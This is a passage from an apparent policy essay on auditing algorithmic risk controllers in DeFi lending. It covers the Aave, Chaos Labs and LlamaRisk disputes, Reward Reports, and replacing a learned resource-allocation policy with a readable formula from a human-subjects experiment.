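After the wrongful liquidations of March 2026, LlamaRisk asked in its *Post-Mortem* to review the tests behind each agent privately, so that Chaos Labs would not have to publish its proprietary logic. In its own *Post-Mortem* discussion, Chaos Labs described several layers of simulation and validation but acknowledged that these did not normally cover settings as stale as the one that failed. A reviewer with the list of tests could have noticed that gap without seeing the model.

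Chaos Labs gave no reason for secrecy in its replies about either incident. Operators of such systems usually keep their code secret because a competitor could copy it or an attacker could use it to search for profitable manipulations. The risk of attack is serious, but secrecy gives limited protection when the settings are public and anyone can probe the controller with trades. Secrecy also conflicts with a stated goal of the Slope2 design, which was to let borrowers predict how quickly their costs would return to normal after a shortage.

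How much to disclose therefore depends on the kind of information. Operators should publish minimums, maximums, rate limits and formula constants, because participants plan around them and outsiders need them to check that the controller complies. Operators can give a trained model to an independent reviewer under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewer needs to be able to run it on altered inputs, because reading the code alone is a poor substitute. If some constants have to stay secret for a time, the operator can publish their fingerprint when they take effect and the constants themselves later. Chaos Labs could have proved when it lowered the floor if it had published a fingerprint before 6 February.

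Whoever reviews a controller should not be competing to operate it. LlamaRisk's *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* (2026) called Chaos Labs' system a "closed-source black box" while offering to take over the work and asking for a substantially larger budget. The criticism can still be right, and much of it rests on public data. But LlamaRisk would show the off-chain code of its planned replacement only to Aave Labs and trusted partners, though key parameters would be in a public registry.

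Since Chaos Labs left Aave, LlamaRisk has recommended parameter changes, Aave Labs has reviewed them, and both have to sign. A second party can therefore veto a setting before it takes effect, a protection Aave's users did not have with the agents. However, LlamaRisk can't independently audit settings it recommended.

### Written reports on the objective

An auditor can learn from the code what a controller optimises, but not which harms its designers left out or how they expected participants to react. In 2022 Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues proposed that developers record this information in Reward Reports, which describe what a learning system optimises, the assumptions behind that choice and the feedback the system receives. Developers update the report after launch as they change the system or discover unexpected effects. The examples in the proposal include a chatbot, a film recommender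 and a traffic controller, but nothing that sets prices.

In a useful report on the collateral controller of Xu and colleagues, the operators would state that the reward leaves out users' losses and that a false token price can increase the reward. They would also make a prediction, such as "bad debts will stay below $50,000 a month", and name the person who must reconsider the reward if the prediction fails. An auditor can then compare the prediction with the log.

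A report like this takes little effort to produce and doesn't expose the model, but nothing makes the controller follow it. The Slope2 proposal already set out its goals, the reasons for them and how Chaos Labs would choose the constants. It left out the constants themselves, which the forum dispute centered on.

### Replacing the policy with a readable rule

Operators can sometimes learn from a trained policy and then stop using it. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tried this with human players in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*. Groups of four shared a pool of up to 200 units. Each round, a manager divided resources from the pool among the players, who chose how much to return and kept the rest. Returned units grew by 40%, so the pool stayed full only if players returned enough.

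The team trained neural networks to imitate human players and used them to train a learned manager. With new human players, the manager produced far more total income than the best of three simple rules, with less inequality. The team then studied how it worked, partly by feeding it false information about the size of the pool. It gave more to the players who had returned the most when the pool was low, and shared more equally when the pool was full. When players returned nothing, it usually cut them off for only one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer to draw them back in.

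From this the team wrote a rule that people can read:

player's allocation = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (player's share of the last returns)

where R is the number of units in the pool and w = (R/200)^22. They chose the power of 22 because it worked best with the simulated players. A player who returned nothing in the last round receives 50 units if the pool is full, about 15 if it holds 190 and about 4 if it holds 180. At 150 the player receives almost nothing. An auditor can check every allocation with a calculator, and players can work out beforehand what selfishness will cost them.

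In the next experiment, the readable rule and the learned manager both produced more income than an allocation strictly proportional to past returns. The team found no difference in income between the two, and the readable rule left less inequality. They then retrained the learned manager on data from 453 more groups and ran a larger comparison, with 80 groups for each. The retrained manager produced somewhat more income than the readable rule, but the rule still left less inequality.

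Players strongly preferred the readable rule and rated it fairer and easier to understand. However, they had read an explanation of how it worked, while Koster and colleagues deliberately told players only the learned manager's goal, so the explanation may have produced some of the preference. The players came from the UK and the US and played for small sums. The only experiment with several games in a row did not include the readable rule, so it is unclear whether experienced players would find ways to exploit it.

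This is a strong reason for an operator to try a readable rule before paying for elaborate audits of an opaque policy. If the rule does nearly as well, the policy's extra gain has to justify the cost of auditing it. The learned policy is still useful as a source of ideas and as a benchmark in simulation. The method works only if the policy has a pattern simple enough to write down, here a link between fairness and the size of the pool. A policy that relies on dozens of interacting inputs may not have one. The readable rule also needs its own stability and manipulation tests, because participants can plan around a formula they know.
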